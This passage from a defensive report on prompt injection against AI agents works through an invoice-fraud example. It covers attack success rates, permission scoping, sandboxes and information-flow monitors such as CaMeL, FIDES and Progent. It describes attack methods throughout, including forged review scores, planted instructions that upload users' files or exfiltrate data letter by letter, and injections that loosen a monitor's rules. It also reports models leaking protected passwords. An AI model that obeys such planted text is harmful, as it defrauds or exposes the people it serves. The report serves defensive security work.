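The attacker in these tests gets better feedback than most criminals would. Someone who emails the invoice company does not see the agent's response and may learn only weeks later whether any money arrived. But many agents send replies, and an attacker can practise on a copy of the agent. The tests also gave the models no real tools and judged what they wrote, so an attack succeeded if the model's text stated a bad decision or revealed a secret.

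The overall rates hide large differences between tasks. In three larger runs of 60 contests, Opus gave away a password it was supposed to protect in 30, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini in 3. The order reversed in a scenario about reviewing academic papers, where an author's reply to reviewers contained a forged update to their scores. Gemini accepted the forgery in 26 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in 1 and Opus in none. In a July rerun with Opus as the only attacker, Gemini accepted it in 47 of 60.

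The forged scores are a form of data injection, like the false account number in the invoice fraud. Opus's clean result is encouraging but does not show that it is immune. If the true success rate were 5%, an attacker would still lose 60 independent contests in a row about one time in twenty. Choi and colleagues' forged comments and tool records also fooled Claude's coding agent, so resisting one kind of forgery is weak evidence that a model will resist another.

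A written instruction can help with this weakness. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph telling the models to prefer the original task material when later additions contradicted it. Acceptance of forged scores fell from 13 of 45 contests to none, while leaks of the protected password stayed at 18 of 45. Across six scenarios, attack success fell from 41% to 26%. Attackers still succeeded on other tasks despite the paragraph, and the results of Nasr and colleagues' tests of prompting defences are a reason not to assume that acceptance of forged scores will stay at zero.

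### The arithmetic of repetition

An attacker who can send one email can usually send a hundred. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The expression in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails. Raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* attempts fail, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one succeeds.

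In late-2025 figures from a Gray Swan benchmark, a strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Narisetty and colleagues give the same figures but attribute them to a test of coding agents. With *p* at 4.7%, the formula predicts higher rates of 38% within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred.

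The formula's estimate is nearly right for ten attempts but far too high for a hundred. The most likely explanation is that attacks succeed easily on some combinations of task and attack goal and hardly ever on others, so after the early successes, further attempts are mostly against the hard combinations.

A very simple model shows that this would be enough. Suppose that attacks on 63% of targets succeed with probability 7.5% per attempt, and attacks on the other 37% never succeed. The average at one attempt is 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%. After *n* attempts the success rate is

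0.63 × (1 − 0.925^*n*)

which comes to 34% at ten attempts and 63% at a hundred, almost exactly what the benchmark found.

Real targets will not divide so neatly, and other explanations fit too. For example, if an attacker's hundred attempts are variations on one idea, a target that resists the first will probably resist the rest. The benchmark also does not show that the remaining 37% are safe, since a different kind of attack, or the thousandth attempt, might succeed against them. Still, the invoice company should not treat 4.7% as its own risk, because its agent does a few particular tasks, and each might be much easier or harder to attack than the average.

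Learning has the opposite effect to differences between targets, because an attacker who improves with each failure will do better than the formula predicts from the first attempt. In Jain and colleagues' results, Opus 4.6 resisted all 315 first attempts, but a true success rate of 0.5% could easily produce that result. At that rate, at least one of fifteen independent attempts would succeed about 7% of the time, close to the observed 7.9%. The rise alone therefore does not prove that the attackers learned. The experiment that removed the attackers' records is much better evidence of learning.

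Operators have some influence over *n*, the number of attempts an attacker can make. They can limit how many messages from one sender reach the agent, and someone may notice an odd email left by a failed attack. Neither helps much against an attacker who tests attacks elsewhere first.

### Rates for newer models

Developers publish test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's cards give unusually detailed results for prompt injection. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, the card for Opus 4.8, unlike other developers' cards, breaks down attack success rates by the kind of environment the agent works in.

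| Model | Agent's environment | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Browser | 8.0%; 1.4% with improved safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding | 0% over 200 attempts, without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th; 57.1% by the 200th with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | Coding | 7.03% at one attempt; 2.09% with safeguards |
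| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | Browser | 0% across 129 scenarios |

The first row comes from Anthropic's test of its browser extension. The two rows for Opus 4.6 come from an earlier VentureBeat article, and the last row comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

The rows do not form a trend. Opus 4.8 has a higher rate in coding than Opus 4.6, but either stronger attacks or a weaker model could explain the difference. Results within one test are more useful. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but attacks usually succeeded eventually when it worked through a graphical interface, so a company cannot apply the rate from one setting to the other. Improved safeguards can make more difference than a better model. In the browser test, Anthropic's older safeguards lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved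 ones lowered it to 1.4%.

Opus 5 is a clear improvement on the late-2025 figures. In Gray Swan's general test, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the newer model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. The card also reports a new weakness, which involves text that users paste in themselves, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026). This matters for the invoice company whenever a clerk copies a supplier's email into the conversation instead of letting the agent fetch it, because the email's text then arrives as part of the clerk's own message. Anthropic has since released stronger models, and Mowshowitz reviewed their system card in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

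For GPT and Gemini models, the most useful figures come from outside tests of older versions. In Gray Swan's tests, 16% of its stored attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a benchmark that The Decoder reported in late 2025, attacks on Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 succeeded up to 92% of the time.

A more recent comparison covers GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was paid for by Anthropic, which makes one of the two products tested. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the results. Trajectory Labs tested Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against OpenAI's Codex in 72 scenarios where successful manipulation would cause irreversible harm, such as fraud or stolen data, and ran each scenario ten times.

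Both products can have an automated reviewer check the agent's actions. With the reviewer on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models, and 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Without it, the success rates were 0.09% on average for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the difference between the companies therefore comes from the models, though the reviewer clearly helped Codex.

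Anthropic did not see the test scenarios beforehand, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting while the Claude models ran at a lower one. Both facts support the test's fairness. The test is limited in what it can show, though, because Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which left out safeguards that both companies build into theirs, and because OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published.

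The larger problem is that Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody revised them after they failed against the newer ones. The zero is therefore the kind of result Nasr and colleagues warned about, even if the attacks were stronger than those on an old public list. It is also less precise than a result from 720 independent attempts, because ten runs of the same attack on the same model will often end the same way. If all 720 were independent, a true success rate of 0.4% would produce no successes about 6% of the time. With only 72 independent results, a true rate as high as 4% would produce no successes about 5% of the time.

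### Attacks outside the laboratory

These tests measure the share of attacks that succeed. The number of incidents also depends on how often agents are attacked in ordinary use, which none of the tests measures. Gray Swan's announcement, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), confuses the success rate with the number of incidents when it warns that 0.5% is serious because agents may process thousands of outside inputs a day. The 0.5% applies only to attacks, and nearly all of those inputs are harmless.

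Suppose the invoice agent reads 2,000 emails a day and one in 10,000 is an attack, so it receives an attack about every five days. If 0.5% of attacks succeed, one would succeed about every 1,000 days. At 8.5%, one would succeed about every two months. These estimates depend on the attack rate, which is invented here and which laboratory tests cannot measure.

They also assume that attackers send average attacks. A criminal who wants this company's $40,000 might first find an email that works on the same model. Gray Swan's reruns suggest that the email could then succeed about half the time if the company's setup closely matched the one used for testing. The setups probably would not match, because an outsider seldom knows an agent's instructions and tools. A well-prepared attacker's realistic chance of success is between 0.5% and 50%, which is too wide a range to plan around.

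There is much less public evidence from real use than from laboratory tests. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak were demonstrations, and Microsoft reported attacks through tool descriptions but did not say how many succeeded. A company could count attempts by searching its own mailbox for planted instructions, but to find the successes it would have to compare changed bank details and completed payments with what its suppliers had asked for.

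## Permissions and identity: limiting what an agent can reach

The invoice company cannot know how often a fraudster would succeed in manipulating its agent, but it can decide what a manipulated agent can do. The main principle is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. This is the most direct way to reduce what OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security staff, calls the "effective blast radius", the harm that remains possible after all the controls have worked.

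Many agents instead run inside their user's own account, with the user's access. If a clerk can open the invoice mailbox, a personal mailbox, the team's shared files and the payment system, an agent in the clerk's signed-in browser can open them too, though it needs only some of them for invoices. This access made the forged click in Claude for Chrome more serious, since the user had usually signed in to Google Docs and Calendar as well as Gmail. Constantin reports that Manifold Security rated that flaw high severity by default and critical for anyone who had switched on "Act without asking".

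An inherited account is also hard to contain once something goes wrong. The accounts system can't distinguish the agent from the clerk, so it can't apply a stricter rule to the agent, and its log records both their actions as the clerk's. Locking the agent out also locks out the clerk.

### Delegated access

With delegated access, the agent has its own identity and borrows a small part of the clerk's authority. OpenAI's guide describes the exchange of credentials involved. For the invoice agent, it could work like this:

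1. The company registers the agent under its own name, separate from any employee's account, and makes someone responsible for it.
2. The clerk signs in and asks the agent to process today's invoices. The company's identity system issues a task token, a piece of data that other systems accept as proof of permission. The token records the clerk, the agent and the purpose.
3. When the agent needs the mailbox, the software around the model exchanges the task token for a narrower one. The new token has a scope, such as "read messages in the invoice mailbox", and an expiry time, perhaps fifteen minutes away.
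4. The mail system checks the token on every request. It refuses to send a message or open another mailbox, and after fifteen minutes it refuses everything.
5. To reach the payment system, the software has to obtain a different token.

These tokens do not need to be in the model's context. OpenAI advises companies to keep credentials out of it, so that a planted instruction cannot get the model to reveal one. The instruction can still make the agent use a token that is still valid, so a short expiry protects mainly against stolen tokens and does little against manipulation during the task.

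A scope can also be too coarse. In one of OpenAI's examples, an invoice agent tries to renew an expiring document-signing subscription so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier and the amount may be within its limits, but renewing the subscription means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. A scope of "payments below $10,000" would allow the renewal, while "payments against an approved invoice" would not.

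Security specialists disagree about how long an agent's identity should last. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, proposes a short-lived identity tied to evidence such as a signature of the agent's current code and model. Systems would check it at every critical operation, so an altered agent would fail. The identity company SpruceID, in its comments to NIST, wanted the identity to persist and only the permissions to be temporary.

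If the invoice company discovers in May that a March payment was fraudulent, its investigators will need a name that still identifies the agent and a way to tell which version was running. A permanent registration with short-lived credentials under it would provide both.

### When one agent delegates to another

For coding agents, a system called CapScope enforces the rule that delegation must not increase authority. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, give each permission two parts: a type of effect (reading, writing or running a command) and a scope, which is a test that the details of a tool call must pass. A permission *p* is no broader than a permission *q* if they have the same type of effect and, for every possible set of details *a*,

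scope of *p* accepts *a* ⇒ scope of *q* accepts *a*

When an agent creates a sub-agent and requests permissions for it, CapScope compares each one with a ceiling for the whole task and drops any that the ceiling does not cover. For example, a ceiling that allows writing anywhere in a folder covers a request to write to one file in that folder.

A language model proposes the permission ceiling using only the developer's request and the names of the project's files. Ordinary code then locks the ceiling before any agent opens a file, so instructions planted in the files cannot raise it.

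Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on a team of four agents that repaired small bugs. One coordinated the work, one ran the tests, one edited the code and one checked the result. The material the agents read included a request for an action that the repair did not need. The researchers ran each of four arrangements 75 times.

| Arrangement | Runs in which the attack succeeded | Runs in which the repair succeeded | Mean time |
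|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| Standard list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for the task, shared by all four agents | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions hardly helped because the attacks involved ordinary-looking work. The shared policy did better, but the editing agent needed permission to change the code, so the agent that read the test output got the same permission. With CapScope, the model still proposed the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the agent that proposed it usually had no permission to carry it out. Agents spent some of the extra time repeating requests that CapScope had already refused.

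All three successful attacks came through an instruction file that loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues explain that an attack can still work if a permission is wider than the job requires, or if planted text leads the coordinating agent to grant the permission the attacker wants. An attacker who knew about CapScope would probably focus on the second method. The test included no such adaptive attack, and it used only five small repairs and one inexpensive model. The gap between 33 and 3 is still good evidence for separating permissions.

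CapScope also relies on one program that supervises every agent, which a chain of agents running through several companies does not have. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, notes that NIST treats delegation through a chain of agents as an open question.

### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST began this work in February 2026 with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which outlined a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

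In an August blog post, Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026), NIST says it wants organisations to treat agents as "first-class entities" with their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates them. It expects existing methods of delegating access to serve many uses. It also singles out financial transactions and health information as areas where a party must not be able to deny its actions later.

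In September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from attackers. In October, it published a second blog post on agents, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

According to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), NIST is still inviting comments and has not decided whether a working demonstration or something else would be most useful. The invoice company can ask a vendor to follow the token guidelines, but there is no finished NIST standard for agent identity that it could write into a contract.

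### Sandboxes and outbound connections

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program can reach only the files, processes and network addresses that its operator allows. It covers cases that tool permissions miss. For example, CapScope might correctly let an agent run a project's tests, but the tests are programs, and a stranger may have altered them. Without a sandbox, the tests can use whatever access the computer gives them.

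To prevent data theft, an operator can also block an agent's outbound connections to all addresses except those on an approved list. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which became available in June 2026, restricts outbound requests that could carry private data to an attacker. Planted instructions can still reach the model and make its answers wrong.

Address lists have often had gaps. Willison's posts tagged "lethal-trifecta", a running record by the programmer Simon Willison, describe several that researchers found:

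- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact Anthropic's own service for programmers. A planted instruction supplied the attacker's access key for that service, and the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account there.
- Salesforce's list still included a web domain whose registration had expired. The researchers registered it themselves and received customer data.
- Claude's tool for fetching web pages could follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul created a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and Claude spelled out the user's name by following one link after another.

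The vendors closed the Salesforce and web-fetching gaps. In the Cowork case, the address was legitimate but the account behind it belonged to an attacker, so checking the address alone could not have helped. The invoice agent has the same problem with email, because it has to contact the company's mail host and could write to anyone through it. The company therefore also needs to limit whom the agent can email.

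### One edit permission on Google's platform

Separate permissions do little to limit agents that share an environment any one of them can alter. *Rogue Agent* (2026), a July report from the security company Varonis, describes such a flaw in Dialogflow CX, a Google service for building customer-service agents. Developers could add blocks of code to an agent. Google ran the blocks for all the agents in a customer's project in one environment, where one block could overwrite the file that controlled how all the others ran.

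An attacker needed only permission to edit one agent's "playbook". By adding a malicious block, the attacker could replace a shared file, read other agents' conversations and make those agents ask users for their passwords. The attacker could then restore the original block so that the settings looked normal. The customer's logs didn't record the change to the shared file. The environment also had unrestricted internet access, which bypassed customers' limits on outbound connections.

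This attack did not involve prompt injection. According to The Hacker News (2026), the flaw affected only agents with code blocks, and the realistic attacker was a malicious insider or someone who had taken over a developer's account. Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June. Neither company knows of any real attack that used it.

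Varonis says it and Google recommend checking past changes to playbooks. But a Google spokesperson, quoted in Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), said customers don't need to take any action. The check still seems worthwhile for anyone who used code blocks before the fix, because the playbook edit is one of the few traces an attacker would have left.

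The right to update a playbook was in effect a right to run any program, but a manager reviewing permissions could easily have mistaken it for a right to edit text. Default permissions can also mislead. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the default permissions on Google's Vertex AI platform let one compromised agent reach data across a customer's project. Google responded by revising its documentation to explain how the platform uses accounts.

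### Dangerous combinations of permissions

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. Willison thinks the way to send data out is usually the easiest to remove, and does not trust filters as a substitute for removing a condition.

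Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this idea beyond theft. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Under the rule, an agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person's approval.

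The difference matters when an attack destroys data without sending it anywhere. Suppose a planted instruction tells the invoice agent to delete every unpaid invoice. Willison's conditions miss this attack because nothing leaves the company. Meta's rule covers it because the agent reads strangers' emails, has access to the accounts and can change them. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule for this reason.

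| Case | Willison's three conditions | Meta's Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| A planted instruction makes the agent email supplier records to a stranger | Covered | Covered |
| A planted instruction makes it delete the company's unpaid invoices | Missed | Covered |
| An agent without private data reads public comments, and one of them makes it delete files | Missed | Missed, unless the files count as a sensitive system |
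| A planted account number appears in the agent's summary, and the clerk pays it | Missed | Missed |
| The agent deletes the wrong invoices by mistake | Missed | Missed |

Willison soon noticed the problem with the file-deleting agent. Writing as simonw in an online discussion of the post, he objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe, although it can do harm without any private data. Meta could reply that a system is sensitive if losing it would cause harm, but then a designer has to judge the possible harm before applying the rule, which is no longer a simple count.

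Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes. It also counts misinformation in an agent's answer among the "lower consequence" results of prompt injection. That label is reasonable for a bad restaurant recommendation, but a false account number in a summary could cost the invoice company $40,000.

Limiting the count to one session creates another gap. Meta allows a designer to start a new session with a fresh context, which would separate the email from the payment. But a false memory from an earlier email or a message from another agent would bring untrusted input into the new session too.

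### Narrower permissions for the invoice agent

The invoice company could divide its agent in two and take away the right to change bank details.

| System | Reading agent | Payment agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice mailbox | Read only | No access | Clerks read and reply |
| Supplier records | Look up a supplier's number | Read only | The accounts team changes bank details after phoning the supplier on a known number |
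| Payment queue | Add an entry | Read an entry and mark it as scheduled | Clerks correct entries |
| Bank | No access | Schedule payments up to $10,000, only to the account on record | The finance manager approves larger payments |

Each queue entry has fields for the supplier's number, invoice number, order number and amount, with no space for other text. Neither agent keeps memories between tasks or has open access to the internet.

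These permissions stop the original fraud. The reading agent can still accept the email's claim that the supplier has changed banks, but the queue has no field for an account number and neither agent can alter the one on record. The protection holds whether the email contains an instruction or only a false statement. The permissions also make supplier records much harder to steal, because the reading agent can look up only a supplier's number and cannot send email.

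A fraudster can still get the reading agent to enter a false amount or a second copy of an invoice. The payment would go to the real supplier, so an outsider would gain nothing, but a dishonest supplier would. An email could also make the reading agent ignore a genuine invoice, and the supplier would be paid late. The payment agent cannot detect any of this from the queue alone. It would need to check where each value came from and compare it with other records. Under a strict reading of the Rule of Two, the payment agent still has all three properties because its entries originate in strangers' emails, but fixed fields greatly reduce what those emails can make it do.

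The company also loses some useful work. Its agent can no longer tell a supplier that a payment is on its way or ask for a missing order number. If a supplier writes "please hold this payment, we sent the wrong boxes", the payment agent won't get the message unless the company adds a field for holds. Someone has to phone about every change of bank, and the $40,000 invoice waits for the finance manager. Suppliers seldom change banks, so the company loses little by giving up the agent's right to update bank details. Losing ordinary correspondence probably matters more, because handling it was a main reason to use an agent instead of a script.

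### General agents and access for each task

Bowley's *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents anytime soon?* makes this objection more generally, arguing that much of what companies want from agents involves private records, outside documents and messages to other people, the combination Willison warns against. Willison feels the conflict too, and reports getting enormous value from coding agents with as few restrictions as possible. Meta concedes that some popular uses will not fit its rule, such as background work that a request for approval would disrupt. OpenAI warns that strict limits may push employees towards tools that nobody supervises, which can make security worse.

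An agent can handle many kinds of tasks without having all its access at once. With temporary permissions like those SpruceID proposes, the same agent could read invoices in the morning and book travel in the afternoon, but it could not open the travel account while reading a supplier's email. Access can also change within a task. Meta gives the example of an agent that browses the web first and opens internal systems only after it loses the ability to communicate externally.

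CapScope provides some evidence that this is practical, since its agents completed nearly as many repairs as unrestricted ones, though more slowly. In two of the failures, the initial forecast left out a permission the repair needed. Such omissions are probably more common in longer and less predictable work. When one occurs, the agent has to stop and ask for more access, and the result depends on how well somebody judges the request.

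Granting access per task also does not help when a single task needs a dangerous combination of permissions. If the clerk asks the agent to read the packaging supplier's email, update the bank details and pay the invoice, the agent gets all the permissions the fraudster needs.

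## Checking each action against where its data came from

When one task involves both reading a stranger's email and making a payment, permissions cannot separate the two. Software outside the model can still check where the account number came from before the payment goes out. An account number from a fraudster's email looks like one from the company's records and goes into the same field of the same payment tool, so their origin is the only useful difference between them.

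### Reference monitors

A reference monitor is a component outside the model that checks every action against a fixed policy before the action takes effect. The idea comes from J. P. Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force. Narisetty and colleagues apply the study's three requirements to agents.

The monitor must run on every action. If the invoice agent can pay through a tool that the monitor watches and also through a browser signed in to the bank, the fraudster can avoid the monitor by getting the agent to pay through the browser. The monitor must also be tamperproof, so that neither the agent nor anyone who writes to it can change the policy. The flaw in Google's Dialogflow CX was a failure of this kind.

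The check must also be small enough for somebody to verify. Somebody can verify a page of payment rules, but not a language model that judges each payment, because nobody can work out in advance how it will respond to every possible email. Narisetty and colleagues add that this requirement is harder to meet if a language model writes the policy, even when ordinary code enforces it.

### Biba's integrity rule

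A monitor needs a policy, and many recent systems use some version of one that Biba set out in 1977. Biba's model gives every program and every piece of data an integrity level, which reflects how far it can be relied on. A program that reads low-integrity data drops to that level, and it cannot write to anything above its own level. If an agent has read inputs with levels ℓ₁, …, ℓₖ, its own level is

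L = min(ℓ₁, …, ℓₖ)

and it may take an action that requires level *m* only if L ≥ *m*.

The clerk's request has a high level and a stranger's email has a low one. Once the invoice agent has read the email, its level drops to low and it may no longer change bank details or make payments. Only endorsement can raise the level again. In endorsement, a trusted source vouches for a particular value or action. For example, the accounts team can endorse a new account number by confirming it with the supplier by phone.

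Applied literally, the rule would stop the agent from paying anything, because every invoice arrives from outside. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, with attacks hidden in the material the agent reads. An ordinary agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks, but 37.5% when the researchers applied policies of this kind to everything in its context. On the Slack tasks, completion fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

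A practical system therefore has to either keep untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions or apply the rule to individual values rather than to the whole agent.

### CaMeL on the invoice agent

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, does both. *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (Schneier on Security, 2025) says it "seems like an important advance" because it treats language models as untrusted components inside a secure framework rather than relying on them to police themselves.

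Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay the invoice in the packaging supplier's latest email. With CaMeL, whose parts TechSpot describes in plain terms, the work could go like this:

1. A planning model reads the clerk's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language: fetch the email, extract the invoice number and amount, look up the supplier's account, and pay.
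2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores the text in a variable that the planning model can name but not read.
3. A second model, with no tools and no memory, reads the email and returns the fields that the program needs.
4. The interpreter attaches a provenance label to each value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. Anything calculated from that value inherits the label.
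5. Before a sensitive call, the interpreter compares the labels with the policy. It can allow the call, block it or ask the clerk.

The fraudster's instruction to change the bank details has no effect, because the program has no such step and the second model cannot add one. The false account number has no effect either, because the program takes the number from the company's records. But the amount comes from the email, so the company's policy might require the amount to match a purchase order.

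The labels matter when the clerk makes a riskier request, such as "update the supplier's bank details from this email, then pay". The plan itself then contains the step the fraudster wanted. The second model extracts the false number as asked, and a system that only separated the two models would save it. CaMeL's interpreter can stop because the number is labelled as coming from an email.

Willison proposed the separation into two models in 2023. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) complained of "alarmingly little progress" over the previous two and a half years and said that CaMeL "finally bucks that trend".

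CaMeL's overhead is moderate on the AgentDojo benchmark. With OpenAI's o3 model, it completed 77% of the tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it is designed to stop succeeded, according to Narisetty and colleagues. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. Tokens are the units of text for which AI providers charge.

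### FIDES and labels that spread

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, also labels data and uses a second model without tools. Its planning model chooses one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does, instead of writing the whole program beforehand. But before the model reads a result, FIDES replaces each untrusted value with a variable name and leaves trusted values visible.

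Each label has two parts. The integrity part is "trusted" or "untrusted", and a value built from several others is untrusted if any of them is. The confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the value. If Ana and Ben may read one record, and Ben and Chen may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. For a message that carries data with permitted readers *S* to recipients *R*, the check is

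R ⊆ S

so every recipient must already have the right to read everything in the message. A separate integrity check governs consequential actions. The company could require that the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient rest on trusted data, while letting the text draw on an untrusted web page.

FIDES can also let a little untrusted information through by allowing the planning model to ask the second model a question whose answer must be yes, no or one item from a fixed list. For instance, it could ask whether a supplier's email requests a hold on the payment. A fraudster who controls the answer could delay a genuine payment but could not choose where the money goes. Costa and colleagues consider a single yes or no unlikely to carry an injection. They left this feature out of their tests because few AgentDojo tasks needed it.

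With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes, but the researchers inspected and discounted all three, leaving none. However, they had labelled every type of field used in an AgentDojo attack as untrusted. The result therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but a company cannot know in advance which types of field attackers will use.

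FIDES's security checks reduced task completion more than CaMeL's did. With the checks on and no attack under way, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks, averaged over the four settings, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Many of the banking tasks it failed told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is supposed to prevent. In others, GPT-4o confused the variable names, a problem that a stronger model reduced. On the travel tasks, completion rose from 41% with GPT-4o to 68% with o1.

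### Progent and rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against rules about the tool's name and inputs, such as "allow payments up to $10,000 to this account", and doesn't use labels. It blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request alone. As the agent learns more, the model may propose new rules, and by then it has read untrusted text. Progent therefore compares the calls that the old policy *P* allows, A(*P*), with those that the new policy *P′* allows. The new policy takes effect automatically only if

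A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing new. CapScope makes a similar comparison when one agent delegates to another. Progent sends any other change for approval, which a person can give or an operator can set to happen automatically.

If the fraudster's email persuades the rule-writing model to permit changes to bank details, Progent detects that the policy has expanded. But it may miss an email that makes the policy narrower. Suppose the first policy allows a payment to any account, and the email then leads the model to restrict payments to the fraudster's account. The new policy allows fewer calls, so Progent accepts it without asking anyone. A rule can state which account number is acceptable, but Progent does not record whether that number came from the company's records or from a stranger.

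Progent has a large practical advantage over the other two systems because it can sit between an existing agent and its tools, whereas CaMeL requires a company to rebuild the agent. When it sits outside the agent, though, Progent does not check actions that use tools built into the agent itself.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on completed tasks. Shi and colleagues had it approve every expansion of the policy automatically, to imitate a careless user. The first policy, without updates, cut the rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules that a model wrote before it had read anything hostile. Only 6% of updates needed approval. With human review of the policies, attack success was zero, but the researchers assumed that the reviewer would reject any malicious address and did not measure how often real reviewers would.

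*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may loosen Progent's rules through the update mechanism. Narisetty and colleagues attacked that mechanism with an injection that presented the harmful action as a necessary step the user had already authorised. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and to write the rules, and ran the test three times on eight tasks in each of three settings. Progent reduced the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and their adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

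Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the adaptive attack's politer wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the lower figure for that attack probably does not mean that Progent handles such attacks better. In one of the three settings, no attack worked even without a defence. On this weak model, Progent also cut the share of tasks completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about fifteen times as many model calls per task.

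| System and model | Attack success, without and with the defence | Tasks completed, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, o3 | None within its scope with the defence | 84% and 77% |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 152 attacks and 0 attacks | 84% and 50%, with no attack |
| Progent, GPT-4o | 39.9% and 1.0% | Little change |
| Progent, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% and 4.2% | 45.2% and 27.1%, under attack |

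The rows use different models, and the last covers only part of the benchmark, so they do not rank the systems.

### Tasks that change as the agent reads

AgentDojo also favours any defence that holds an agent to its first plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. For example, an agent asked to pay a named bill can plan both steps in advance, reading the file and sending the money. The outside text almost never contains an instruction that the agent should follow, so a defence loses almost nothing by ignoring every instruction in it.

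Li and colleagues' own benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks and 560 attack cases in shopping, software projects and daily life. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells the visitor to log in first. Tasks average about seven steps, twice as many as in AgentDojo. Li and colleagues tested ten defences and found almost all of them either insecure or too restrictive. Progent lost much of its usefulness because a model has difficulty writing accurate rules for more than thirty tools.

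In later tests reported in *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, Progent completed 6.7% of the tasks and an undefended agent completed 46.7%.

These results are more worrying for a company that wants a general assistant than for one that wants an agent to pay its invoices. A fixed plan suits predictable work such as matching an invoice to an order and paying the account on record. Handling the rest of the supplier's correspondence is closer to the tasks in AgentDyn.

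### Systems from late 2026

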